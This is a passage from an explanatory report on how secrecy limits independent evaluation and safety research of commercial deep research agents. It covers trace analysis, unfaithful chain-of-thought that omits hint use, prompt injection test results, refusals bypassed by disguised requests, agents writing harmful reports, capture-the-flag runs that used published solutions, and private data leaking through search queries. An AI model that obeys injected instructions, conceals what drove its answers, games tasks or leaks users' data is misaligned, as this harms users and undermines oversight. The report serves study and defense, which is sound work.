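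Anthropic's engineers had the same trouble before they added full tracing to Claude Research. Anthropic says they couldn't tell whether the agents missed obvious information because of bad queries, poor choices of sources or broken tools. Tracing let them diagnose the failures and fix them systematically. This evidence is anecdotal, since Anthropic doesn't report how often each cause occurred. Outsiders have only the example prompts, so they are in a much worse position than the engineers were.

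A complete trace isn't easy to read, though. For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 inside two open harnesses on 465 tasks from public tests, producing 2,790 full logs. They divided each log into stretches of work with a single aim, such as checking a source. Language models proposed possible errors, and seven experts confirmed, corrected or added to them. Each expert spent over 300 hours on this, which works out to about 45 minutes of expert time per run.

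The experts found a harmful error in 67.7% of all runs. They also found errors in 36.9% of the runs that ended in a correct answer, so a run can score well even when its research is flawed. For now, patient human reviewers find such errors more reliably than language models do. Wang and colleagues tested the models without help on 1,000 of these logs. GPT-5.4 identified the first error in 14.9% of them. The best result was 24.1%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a procedure that lists the agent's claims, checks the evidence for each one and traces which later steps depend on it. The logs averaged about 12 stretches each, so picking one at random would be right roughly 8% of the time.

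Wang and colleagues also found that agents searched often but made relatively few errors when they did. Errors were much more frequent per step when the agent made a decision or wrote its final answer. This limits the value of a log like OpenAI's, which gives the most detail about searches and opened pages. To understand a bad decision, a reader would want the reasoning behind it.

### Would the full reasoning explain the answer?

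Researchers call a model's stated reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what actually led to the answer. In one common test, they ask a model a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on reasoning models in 2025. When the models relied on the hint, the rate at which they admitted it was often below 20%. At that rate, someone who read all of the reasoning would miss the hint's influence in more than four out of five of those cases. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites the result as part of "extensive" evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

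Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself, and *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several. Researchers can make the model answer without reasoning, or replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary. They can also insert a mistake, which should affect the answer if the model is relying on what it wrote. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserted mistakes to measure how much the written reasoning constrains what the model writes next, and concluded that this depends on how difficult the task is.

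Some of the evidence is more favorable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. But it cites a 2026 study in which models often kept reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That comparison used only one kind of hint, on one multiple-choice test.

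A deep research agent's notes may or may not shape its answer. An agent can't know what is on a new web page without reading it, so its notes should affect the answer when that answer depends on recent facts. On a familiar topic, the model might already have an answer and look for pages that agree with it. The trace would look like ordinary research in both cases.

Most of this evidence comes from short questions rather than long web searches. In a research run, the closest equivalent of a hint might be a page where a manufacturer calls its own product the best on the market. To find out whether the page influenced a recommendation, a tester could edit it and run the agent again. The tester would need a stored copy of the web pages and a search tool they control, which the commercial products don't provide.

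*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a gap between what open-weight models acknowledge in their reasoning, which anyone can read in full, and what they acknowledge in their answers. If a commercial agent's reasoning contains a similar admission, a summary of that reasoning might leave it out.

More reasoning text would not necessarily improve monitoring. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested whether six reasoning models stated what had guided their decisions, and whether other models could detect misbehaviour by reading their reasoning. Both results varied from model to model, and the monitors often flagged harmless reasoning.

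Faithfulness may also depend on training that outsiders can't inspect. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training method that encourages a model to put as much information as possible about its output into its reasoning. The method restored much of this information in models that earlier training had made harder to monitor. In other models, it also helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. So results from one model may not apply to another, and a company could make its agent's reasoning more or less informative without users noticing.

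A record of actions doesn't have this weakness, because the software logs a query whether or not it appears in the model's reasoning. A complete list of queries, results and opened pages would be more useful for understanding search failures than any amount of reasoning text. The reasoning can still help readers understand the model's decisions, but they should check it against the sources.

### Carnot: steps that users can edit and rerun

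A user who can change one step and rerun it doesn't have to rely on the model's explanation. *Carnot* (Russo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from MIT that works this way. The system turns a question into a plan of separate operations, such as filtering documents with a language model or running Python code. Each operation gets its own cell in a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. Carnot waits for the user to review the plan before running anything.

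In Carnot, the user can read a short description of each step, its code or prompt, or its raw inputs and outputs, and can run the steps one at a time. After an edit, Carnot reruns the changed step and keeps earlier results that the edit doesn't affect. In ChatGPT, users can edit the plan and redirect a run, but OpenAI doesn't describe a way to rerun one step and keep the rest.

Russo and colleagues give the example of an analyst who wants to know the most common complaints about a company's products. After the first few steps, the analyst discovers that the filter for complaints uses only the star ratings, not the written reviews. The analyst corrects the filter's prompt, and Carnot continues without loading the data again. In an ordinary deep research product, the only sign of this mistake might be a polished report that mentions surprisingly few complaints.

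Carnot shows that a language model rejected a particular review, but not why. The user can rewrite the prompt and see whether the decision changes, which is a more direct test than prompting the model for an explanation. The code is public, so other developers can build on it.

Carnot's task is also easier than a web research agent's, because it works on files that the user uploads. Those files stay the same between runs, and Carnot doesn't rely on an outside search engine to select which of them it processes. To offer the same control over web research, a developer would also have to save the search results and a copy of every page the agent opened.

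## How secrecy limits independent evaluation

Secrecy makes commercial agents harder to test because a company can change its agent without saying so, choose settings that testers don't know about, and search an index that nobody else can use. Fuller disclosure would remove or at least ease these problems, but testers would still face a web that keeps changing, agents that research the same question differently each time, and test answers that have leaked online. These remaining problems affect any agent that searches the live web, including a fully open one.

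### Changes to the product and its settings

OpenAI moved ChatGPT's agent from o3 and o4-mini to GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and announced the new model in a post on X, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*. But in its release note of February 10, as copied in Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026), OpenAI promised more accurate reports without naming the model. A tester who relied on the release notes could have compared scores from January and March without knowing that they came from different models.

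The same note describes a release to Plus and Pro subscribers first, so for a few days the version a user got could depend on their subscription.

Developers could avoid unannounced changes by using OpenAI's dated research snapshots until the company shut them down on July 23, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced the shutdown on April 22, giving 92 days' notice. OpenAI promises at least three months' notice for specialised models like these and six for generally available ones.

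Forkast and *o3-deep-research*, a page from an independent model tracker, instead give December 26, 2026 as the retirement date for o3-deep-research. The tracker lists the model in two cloud regions, Norway East and West US, so the later date probably applies to Microsoft's copy. If so, testers with access to that copy can keep using the snapshot until then. By November, OpenAI listed only upcoming shutdowns on its deprecations page, so a reader who checks the current version won't find the July date.

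Even while the snapshots were available, testing them wasn't the same as testing ChatGPT, which clarifies and rewrites the user's question first. OpenAI also lets developers cap the number of tool calls in a run, but it doesn't say in its guide whether ChatGPT applies its own cap.

A hidden setting can matter as much as the choice of model. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B with the same search tool at different levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy rose from 24.9% at low effort to 42.9% at high effort, where the model made about eight times as many searches. The companies don't publish the equivalent setting for their chat products.

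### Problems that affect open agents too

*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) repeated calls that agents had made earlier to online services and checked whether the results were identical. Services for software developers returned the same result 90% of the time, but scholarly and government sources that rank search results did so only 19–25% of the time. Most of these services still worked but gave different answers. An agent that researches science or policy may therefore find different material a few months later, even if nobody has changed the agent.

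The same agent can also find different material on the same day. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave one cybersecurity prompt to Google's April 2026 developer agent ten times. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of items in both by the number in either. The median was 0.12 for names of organisations, products, techniques and so on, and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so two reports shared about two.

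Two reports can cite different pages for the same claim, and well-known items such as threat actors and countries overlapped much more than product names. The test also used only one prompt. Still, a reader who checks one report's sources learns little about the next report's sources. Pykälä and Kaski couldn't tell how much of the variation came from finding different pages and how much from writing differently about the same pages, because Google's API doesn't let them separate the two. With an open agent, they could have saved the pages from one run and had the model write from them several times.

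Results vary less on tests with clear right answers, but they still vary. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents and concludes that a gain of three percentage points between two single runs of a benchmark can be due to chance alone. Results varied even when the researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which appears to analyze the same experiment, uses a power analysis to estimate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark, and a 1-point gain about 36. Large differences are more likely to hold across runs. In *TaxoBench* (2026), researchers ran seven deep research agents three times each, and the best and worst agents kept their ranks even though live searches added variation.

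Leaked answers can raise a score without any improvement in research. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for leaks in medical benchmarks. On 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them. StepFun's agent did so for 9, and Valyu's agent did so for none, probably because it searches curated sources such as PubMed. But on questions drawn from PubMed articles, the rate for Valyu's agent was 78%.

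The leaks can't have added much to Gemini's score, which was 99% with web search and 97% without. They matter more on harder questions. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight agent from Alibaba, usually reached the right answer soon after opening a page that contained the answer. On MedMCQA, another medical exam set, its accuracy rose from 19% just before it opened such a page to 79% just after. The researchers estimate that leaks inflated its overall score by up to 4% on the medical questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

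Secrecy makes these leaks harder to find. With Tongyi DeepResearch, the researchers could read every query and page and see when the answer changed. The commercial agents gave them only final answers, summaries and lists of visited web addresses, so they had to match pages to questions and check them by hand. They could count the leaks but not trace their effect on the agents' reasoning.

An agent may also know the answer before it searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that agents can score well by guessing from memory and using the web mainly to confirm the guess. On its new questions about recent and obscure facts, models without web access got less than 2% right. Agents with web access scored much lower than on older tests and ranked in a different order.

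### What two scores can and can't show

Suppose that a closed product answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and an open agent answers 45. The first thing to check is whether 100 questions are enough to show a real difference. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*):

- closed product: √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points
- open agent: √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) = 0.050, or 5.0 points
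- difference between them: √(0.049² + 0.050²) = 0.070, or 7.0 points.

The closed product leads by 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 29 points (1.96 standard errors, or 13.7 points, either side of the difference).

This calculation treats the two scores as independent. If both agents answered the same questions and the tester kept the individual results, the interval may be narrower. For example, if the closed product alone was right on 20 questions and the open agent alone was right on 5, the standard error of the difference falls to 4.8 points, and the interval runs from about 6 to 24 points. Testers can't make this comparison when a company publishes only a total score.

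More questions would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't explain the gap. The two systems differ in their models, harnesses and search backends, and the scores reflect only the combined effect of these differences. The scores would be the same if the closed product's model accounted for all 15 points, or if its model lowered its score by 5 points while its harness added 8 and its search backend added 12.

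To find out which parts account for a closed product's higher score, a tester has to change one part at a time. Suppose putting the closed product's model into the open agent raises the score from 45% to 53%, adding the closed harness raises it to 55%, and adding the closed search backend raises it to 60%. In that order, the model contributes 8 points, the harness 2 and the search backend 5. Another order could give different numbers, because a good search backend may help a weak model more than a strong one. Testing every combination of the three parts takes eight versions of the agent. Distinguishing a 5-point effect from zero would take about 750 questions, or fewer if the versions mostly agree on which questions they get right.

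Researchers have measured how harnesses affect scores by using models they control. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open-weight models in each of five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The harness, including how well it suited a particular model, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. They also cite Starace (2026), who found differences of up to 28 points between harnesses on GAIA.

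In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), swapping one coding harness for another changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one, and no harness led on average across the seven models. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, and in all of these comparisons it depended on the model. So a tester can't measure what a harness adds to an open model and subtract that from a commercial product's score.

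### DeepResearchGym: the same search tool for every agent

Evaluators can also swap the search backend if the agent allows it. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) provides a free search tool over two stored collections of web pages. One has about 87 million English pages collected in 2022 (part of ClueWeb22), and the other has more than 180 million from a crawl in late 2024 (part of FineWeb). The tool converts queries and pages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and returns the pages closest to the query. Because neither the pages nor the ranking method changes, the same query should return the same results months later.

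A second function returns the stored text of a page, so a grader can check a citation against the version the agent read even if the live page has changed or disappeared. Researchers can use the FineWeb collection immediately but must sign a research licence to use ClueWeb22.

Ning and colleagues tested seven systems on 1,000 questions that people had typed into Bing. They chose questions that had led users to click on many pages. A language model extracted the main points from those pages and checked how many each report covered. It also graded citations, giving full credit when the source supported the claim and half credit for partial support. They tested the open systems twice, once with the systems' usual commercial search service and once with the shared tool on ClueWeb22.

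| System | Key points covered, own search | Key points covered, shared search | Citation support, own search | Citation support, shared search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's research model (closed) | 72.5% | – | 55.7% | – |
| OpenAI's search model (closed) | 40.0% | – | 57.7% | – |
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6% | 64.7% | 89.1% | 85.4% |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9% | 42.8% | 85.9% | 81.3% |
| Hugging Face's deep research agent | 33.0% | 35.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
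| Search-o1 | 28.9% | 29.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Search-R1 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two systems write short answers and served mainly as a low baseline. The near-zero citation scores come from systems that don't cite sources.

The systems mostly keep their overall ranking when they switch to the shared search tool, as Ning and colleagues conclude, but the switch changes some comparisons. OpenDeepSearch and Hugging Face's agent tie when each uses its own search, but OpenDeepSearch leads by almost eight points when both use the shared tool. Results for individual questions changed more, especially for citations.

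The key points used for grading came from pages that users had clicked in ClueWeb22, the collection the shared tool searches. This gives the tool an advantage on this test, so the higher coverage with it doesn't show that it is better than commercial search. The automatic grades do seem reasonable. They agreed well with the choices of seven people who compared pairs of reports without knowing which system wrote them, though all seven were co-authors.

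The blank cells in the table are the main limitation. Perplexity's model scores 12 points higher on coverage than GPT-Researcher, but testers couldn't connect it to the shared tool, so they can't tell how much of its lead comes from better search.

Another problem with the OpenAI row is that it probably can't be repeated. The model appears to be gpt-4o-search-preview, which OpenAI shut down on the same day as its research snapshots. GPT-4.1 mini, the language model that graded every report, is due to be shut down on January 14, 2027.

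### BrowseComp-Plus: separating the model from the search tool

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers, but no list of the pages that support those answers. To turn it into a test with a fixed collection of pages, Chen and colleagues gave o3 each question with its answer and had it search the web for supporting pages. Fourteen student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking that the pages supported every clue in the question and looking for missing evidence. The resulting test has 830 questions.

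A collection that contained only useful pages would make searching too easy. So Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for each, and added the results as distractors. The final collection has 100,195 documents. On average, a question has about six documents with evidence and 76 distractors.

They then tested models with different *retrievers*, the parts of search tools that pick documents for a query. BM25 is an older method that matches words, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B compares meanings. In most tests, each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for selected models.

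| Model | With BM25 | With Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 6.9 |

GPT-5 beats o3 when both use the same retriever, but o3 with the better retriever beats GPT-5 with the worse one by almost eight points. Someone who saw only those last two scores and didn't know about the retrievers would conclude that o3 was the better model. Anyone who compares two commercial agents with hidden search backends is in the same position.

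The table also shows that the order of upgrades changes how much of a gain is credited to each component. GPT-5 with the better retriever scores 55.5 points higher than GPT-4.1 with BM25. If the tester upgrades the retriever first, the retriever accounts for 20.8 of these points and the model for 34.7. If the tester upgrades the model first, the retriever accounts for only 14.2 and the model for 41.3. Both splits are valid, so a careful tester would report both.

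In another test, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B all the supporting documents instead of having them search. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% correctly, compared with 10.4% when it had to search with the better retriever. Most of these models' failures therefore came from not finding the evidence rather than not understanding it. This was partly due to the models themselves, since Qwen3-32B averaged fewer than one search per question.

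The harness also affected performance, as GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could open whole documents as well as see their first 512 tokens.

A collection of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web. Chen and colleagues added over nine million pages and found that the better retriever still gave better results. The larger collection is closer to 100 times the size of the original than the roughly ten times they report. They tested only two weak models on it, and for Qwen3-32B the better retriever's advantage shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. So the ranking of the retrievers seems fairly reliable, but the size of the gap may not carry over to the web.

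Later work has addressed part of this problem. *CORE* (2026), a November paper on search methods, uses all 830 questions and a version of the benchmark in which systems search more than 553 million documents from an independently built collection.

Neither the original nor the larger version can test ChatGPT deep research, Gemini's Deep Research or Claude Research as users get them, because these products use their own search and users can't replace it with a fixed collection. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5 with a simple harness and their own search tool, so the 70.1% score is for that combination, not for ChatGPT.

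Until July 2026, testers could run OpenAI's o3-deep-research, now retired, on a fixed collection of documents. OpenAI required at least one data source, but developers could use their own server or stored files instead of web search. Such a test would not have included ChatGPT's usual preparation of the prompt. It may still be possible on Microsoft's service.

Even when the documents are fixed, testers can lose access to the models. OpenAI plans to shut down the 2025 versions of GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4.1, which graded the answers, in January 2027. After that, testers can still repeat the experiments with Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120B, whose weights they can download, but they'll need a different grader.

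### Grading the reports

Testers can still evaluate a closed product by its reports. Without knowing how the agent works, they can check whether a link opens and whether the linked page supports the claim.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the links in reports that the Gemini and OpenAI agents had written for 100 research questions. It classed a link as invented if the link didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, 13.3% of Gemini's links and 3.5% of OpenAI's had probably never existed. A typical Gemini report had about 15 invented links and a typical OpenAI report had one or two, partly because Gemini's reports had almost three times as many links overall.

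The archive is incomplete, so some of the pages counted as invented may have been real. But there is no obvious reason that would affect Gemini's links so much more than OpenAI's, so the result is good evidence that those Gemini reports had a citation problem, whatever the cause.

Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, while Gemini's may combine addresses from several pages into new ones, but they say they can't verify this without access to the systems. OpenAI states that its agent can't visit addresses it has made up. This is consistent with what they suggest about OpenAI's agent, but the agent might still cite addresses it can't visit.

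A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. *ReportBench* found that 78.9% of OpenAI's cited statements matched their sources, compared with 72.9% of Gemini's. OpenAI's references were more likely than Gemini's to appear in the expert surveys (38.5% against 14.5%). In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which covers investment reports, between 10% and 20% of claims couldn't be verified from their citations. One report stated that a British investigation of Amazon closed in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives November 3.

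The same benchmark includes a true claim about the price of a company takeover, cited to a link that had never existed. Whether this claim passed would depend on whether the grader checked only the facts or only the citation. *CompareDR* (2026) handles such cases by asking the grader for two verdicts, one on whether the original citation supports the claim and one on whether all the available evidence does. The grader may not use additional sources to excuse a bad citation.

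Overall quality is harder to grade than citations. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) compares automatic grades with human experts' grades. The two sets of grades differed by an average of 0.72 points on a 0–4 scale for quality, and by 0.29 on a 0–2 scale for whether sources supported the claims. If two reports are half a point apart on quality, the experts might well prefer the one with the lower automatic grade. Averaging over many reports helps, unless the grader consistently favours one product's style.

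These tests can show that one product made fewer citation errors than another on the same questions at the time, and can reveal faults that users should look for. But they can't show whether the model, harness or search backend caused a fault, or whether the current version still has it. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) graded academic surveys by the Google and OpenAI agents, but drew only broad conclusions because it covered few reports and the companies updated the agents so often.

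## How secrecy limits safety research

Anyone can check a report's citations by opening the linked pages, but safety researchers often need more than the finished report. They may want to know what an agent would do with its safeguards switched off, or at which step it picked up a malicious instruction, and usually only the company can find out. OpenAI has published some results of this kind for its first deep research agent. Much of the other detailed evidence comes from experiments on open agents, and those results may not apply to commercial ones.

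### Four risks

Deep research agents read a lot of text written by strangers, and some of it may contain instructions meant for the agent. Security researchers call this attack *prompt injection*. OpenAI says it could make the agent give a wrong answer, such as recommending the wrong product, or reveal something private from the conversation, such as an access key in a user's code. Gavish (2026), a member of Google's AI security team, warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve this problem once and move on.

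An agent can also leak private data without instructions from an attacker, because its search queries may include details from the user's files. Google advises developers to be cautious about letting its agent summarise sensitive internal data while it can browse the web. This risk is practical, since Google says the December 2025 version of the agent can research Gmail and Drive data alongside public websites.

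The third risk is to people who never use the agent. Someone's address, relatives and hobbies may appear on separate websites that each reveal little, and an agent can quickly combine them into a profile.

Agents also make harmful material easier to find and combine. One of OpenAI's outside testers used deep research to identify the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. A determined person could perhaps have found these by hand, but the agent does the searching.

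### OpenAI's system card

OpenAI's system card for the first version of its agent has the fullest safety results that any of the three companies is known to have published for a research product. OpenAI tested the agent against five kinds of prompt injection attack, before and after adding its safeguards. "Multimodal" attacks use more than text. The counts below are calculated from the percentages OpenAI reports.

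| Aim of the attack | Text, before | Text, after | Multimodal, before | Multimodal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent answer "hacked" or similar | 8 of 198 | 0 of 197 | 3 of 32 | 0 of 39 |
| Make it answer "access granted" or similar | 6 of 192 | 0 of 196 | 3 of 28 | 0 of 32 |
| Put a random location in the answer | 7 of 200 | 1 of 197 | 5 of 27 | 1 of 38 |
| Recommend or advertise a website | 6 of 197 | 0 of 197 | 2 of 37 | 0 of 35 |
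| Produce an irrelevant translation | 3 of 199 | 0 of 198 | 5 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
| All five | 30 of 986 (3.0%) | 1 of 985 (0.1%) | 18 of 161 (11.2%) | 1 of 181 (0.6%) |

The safeguards clearly helped, but the multimodal samples are small. Even with no successes in 35 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 8%. All five attacks try to change the agent's answer, so the table doesn't measure how often an attacker could extract private data. OpenAI relies partly on restricting web addresses to prevent such extraction. It expects some real attacks to be more advanced than those in its test set.

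For requests about individuals, OpenAI measured how well the agent followed its policies on personal data. With the safeguards, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.96 on 55 human-written examples and from 0.78 to 0.98 on 200 computer-generated ones. If each example is scored as a pass or a fail, failures on the human-written set fell from about 17 to two. OpenAI hasn't published the examples, so outsiders can't tell how many are direct requests for something like a home address and how many would require the agent to piece together a profile.

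OpenAI also rated the model under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking catastrophic risks. It gave the model a "medium" rating in all four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Medium was the highest rating at which the policy allowed release, and this was the first OpenAI model to reach that rating for cybersecurity. In biology, OpenAI judged that the agent could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. It added that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. Help at that level would have meant a high rating.

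OpenAI describes these capability tests as a lower bound. Better prompts, further training, longer runs or a different harness might bring out abilities that the tests missed. This caution is reasonable for any model, and especially for an agent whose performance depends so much on its harness.

### The 23-day gap

OpenAI published the system card for deep research on February 25, 2025, 23 days after launching the product. Critics had asked at launch why a product based on o3 had no system card or published Preparedness results. OpenAI had not yet released the full o3 model, so there was no earlier system card for it.

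OpenAI says it completed safety tests, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews before launching the agent, then did more testing before widening access. Willison (2025) noted that the system card came out on the day OpenAI began extending the agent from its $200-a-month plan to its $20 one. By then, people had been using the agent for over three weeks while outside researchers had no results to examine, though OpenAI could fairly say that it published the results before most of its paying customers got the product.

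The card is almost two years old and describes a model that OpenAI has since replaced. It's unclear whether OpenAI repeated the tests on later versions of the agent.

### What Google and Anthropic have published

It's also unclear whether Google or Anthropic has published comparable results for its research product. The closest documents from Google cover the underlying models.

The developer agent that Haas and Basu Mallick announced in December 2025 ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Google had published that model's card in November, along with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers severe risks such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The current agents use Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the newer model's limitations and the approach to safety testing.

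Google published these documents before it released the agents they apply to, which is better timing than OpenAI's. But a test of the model alone may miss problems that appear only after dozens of searches. Google sometimes writes cards for more specialised systems. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists separate ones for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

The *Gemini* profile in the AI Agent Index, a project hosted at MIT, also relies on model-level results. The profile covers the Gemini app, but its safety results come from the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. It also cites Google's statement that "external raters", whom Google doesn't name, help test the app for unknown problems.

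Google has published more about how it tests for injections. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes attacks that adapt to the model's defences and run continuously against successive versions of Gemini. This is a more demanding test than a fixed set of attacks like OpenAI's. But the paper covers Gemini in general. For Deep Research, Google's developer guide offers advice, such as using files only from trusted sources and reviewing citations, but no test results.

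Anthropic's June 2025 engineering article about Claude Research covers design and performance but not safety tests. Anthropic publishes system cards for its Claude models, but users can't be sure which card applies to Research without knowing which model runs it. A card for a single model might also not cover a prompt injection that one subagent reads and passes on to the lead agent.

### What outsiders can't test

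The biggest obstacle for outsiders is that they can't test the model without its safeguards. OpenAI could, and it tested the model on long questions about creating biological threats. A research-only version without the final safety training scored above 20% in each category, while the released version refused and scored zero on the steps needed for physical success. Someone with access only to the product would have seen the refusals and learned little about what the model could do if an attacker got past them.

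When ChatGPT refuses a request, it's also hard to tell which defence is responsible. OpenAI lists several defences against harmful requests, including safety training, a blocklist, and software that classifies and filters the output. They fail in different ways, since a blocklist misses whatever isn't on it, while a trained refusal may disappear when someone rewords the request. The personal-data score in OpenAI's own comparison rose after the company added safeguards, but this doesn't fully settle the question, because the card doesn't show how much of the gain came from training and how much from the blocklist.

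Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's prompt injection test on a newer version because the attacks are private. Even if they write their own attacks, they may not know when the model has changed. Google's page for its December 2025 agent now names Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model, but the original announcement named Gemini 3 Pro. If the page is right, earlier safety results for that agent may come from a different model than the one it uses today, even though the version name is the same.

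Records of individual runs can also change what researchers conclude from a score. OpenAI tested its agent on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. With web access, it solved 56.8% of college-level exercises on a single attempt. OpenAI then read through the runs and found that in some of them the agent had found hints or published solutions online. Removing those runs lowered the rate to 39%, and lowered the rate on professional-level exercises from 29.6% to 17.7%. The agent then did about as well without the web as with it. An outsider with only the original scores would probably have concluded that web access made the agent much better at hacking.

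### Faults that outsiders have found

Testing a closed product from outside, often called black-box testing, can still uncover serious faults. OpenAI invited outside testers, known as red teamers, to attack its agent before release. They got around some of its refusals by disguising their requests.

In a separate exercise on risky advice, such as help with planning an attack, red teamers ranked responses from different models by safety. They preferred the agent's response to GPT-4o's 59.2% of the time, but to o3-mini's only 45.4% of the time. OpenAI turned these conversations into an automated test, on which the agent gave a safe response 67% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o, 61% for o3-mini and 68% for o1.

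Invited testing isn't fully independent, because the company chooses the testers and decides what to publish. Researchers can also test agents without an invitation. In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got Gemini Deep Research to write detailed reports in response to harmful questions, and shared their findings with the affected companies before releasing operational details. They present the results as a set of cases, so the paper doesn't give a failure rate. A harmful report is evidence of a fault whether or not anyone knows how the agent works. Refusals are much weaker evidence that the agent is safe, because a different request might still produce a harmful report.

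### Experiments on open agents

Chen and colleagues did most of their work on open agents, where they could change one part at a time and examine the model's internal activity. They gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety test, to the open-weight model QwQ-32B and to WebThinker, an open research agent running on the same model. Using another language model to judge the responses, they found that QwQ-32B alone refused essentially every request, whereas WebThinker complied with 42%.

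To find out why, they added parts of the agent to the plain model one by one. Assigning it a research role raised compliance to 16%, web access raised it to 19%, long examples raised it to 23%, and the full sequence of planning, searching and writing raised it to 42%. The plain model starts at 7% in this comparison, not zero, so the paper's measurements aren't entirely consistent. The smaller increases may therefore not mean much, but the final one is more convincing.

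Chen and colleagues also trained two *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One predicted whether the model would refuse, with 89% test accuracy, and the other predicted whether the material was harmful, with 91%. In WebThinker, harmful material built up gradually over many searches. By the time the model was writing the report, the harm probe clearly classified the material as harmful, but the refusal probe still didn't predict a refusal. A safety check that examines each search separately could miss this kind of buildup.

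They then used the harmfulness probe to stop runs that triggered it repeatedly, which cut compliance on StrongREJECT from 42% to 5%. They warn that the method may also block ordinary questions, an effect they still need to measure. A company could add a similar monitor to its own agent, but outsiders can't, because they have no access to a closed model's internal activity.

In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) studied leaks through search queries. They built 1,001 chains of questions, most of which require the agent to find something in a company's private files and then use it in a web search. In one example, the agent looks for a supermarket's growth in online traffic, which is 15% according to the private files. It then searches the web for something else involving that figure. Neither search reveals much on its own, but someone who saw both could guess the private figure.

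A second language model played the eavesdropper, seeing only the web queries. Gurung and colleagues counted a leak if it could work out any private fact, at least in part. They report these results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model:

| Version of the model | Chains fully solved | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to find answers | 59.3% | 51.8% |
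| Trained to find answers and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |

Training the model only to find answers made it leak more, partly because it sent about twice as many web queries. Warning the original model about leaks in its prompt reduced them only slightly, to 25.5%. The privacy training reduced leaks much more, with almost no loss of accuracy. The privacy-trained model still searched more than the original, but it named the company in 16.8% of its queries instead of 42.9%.

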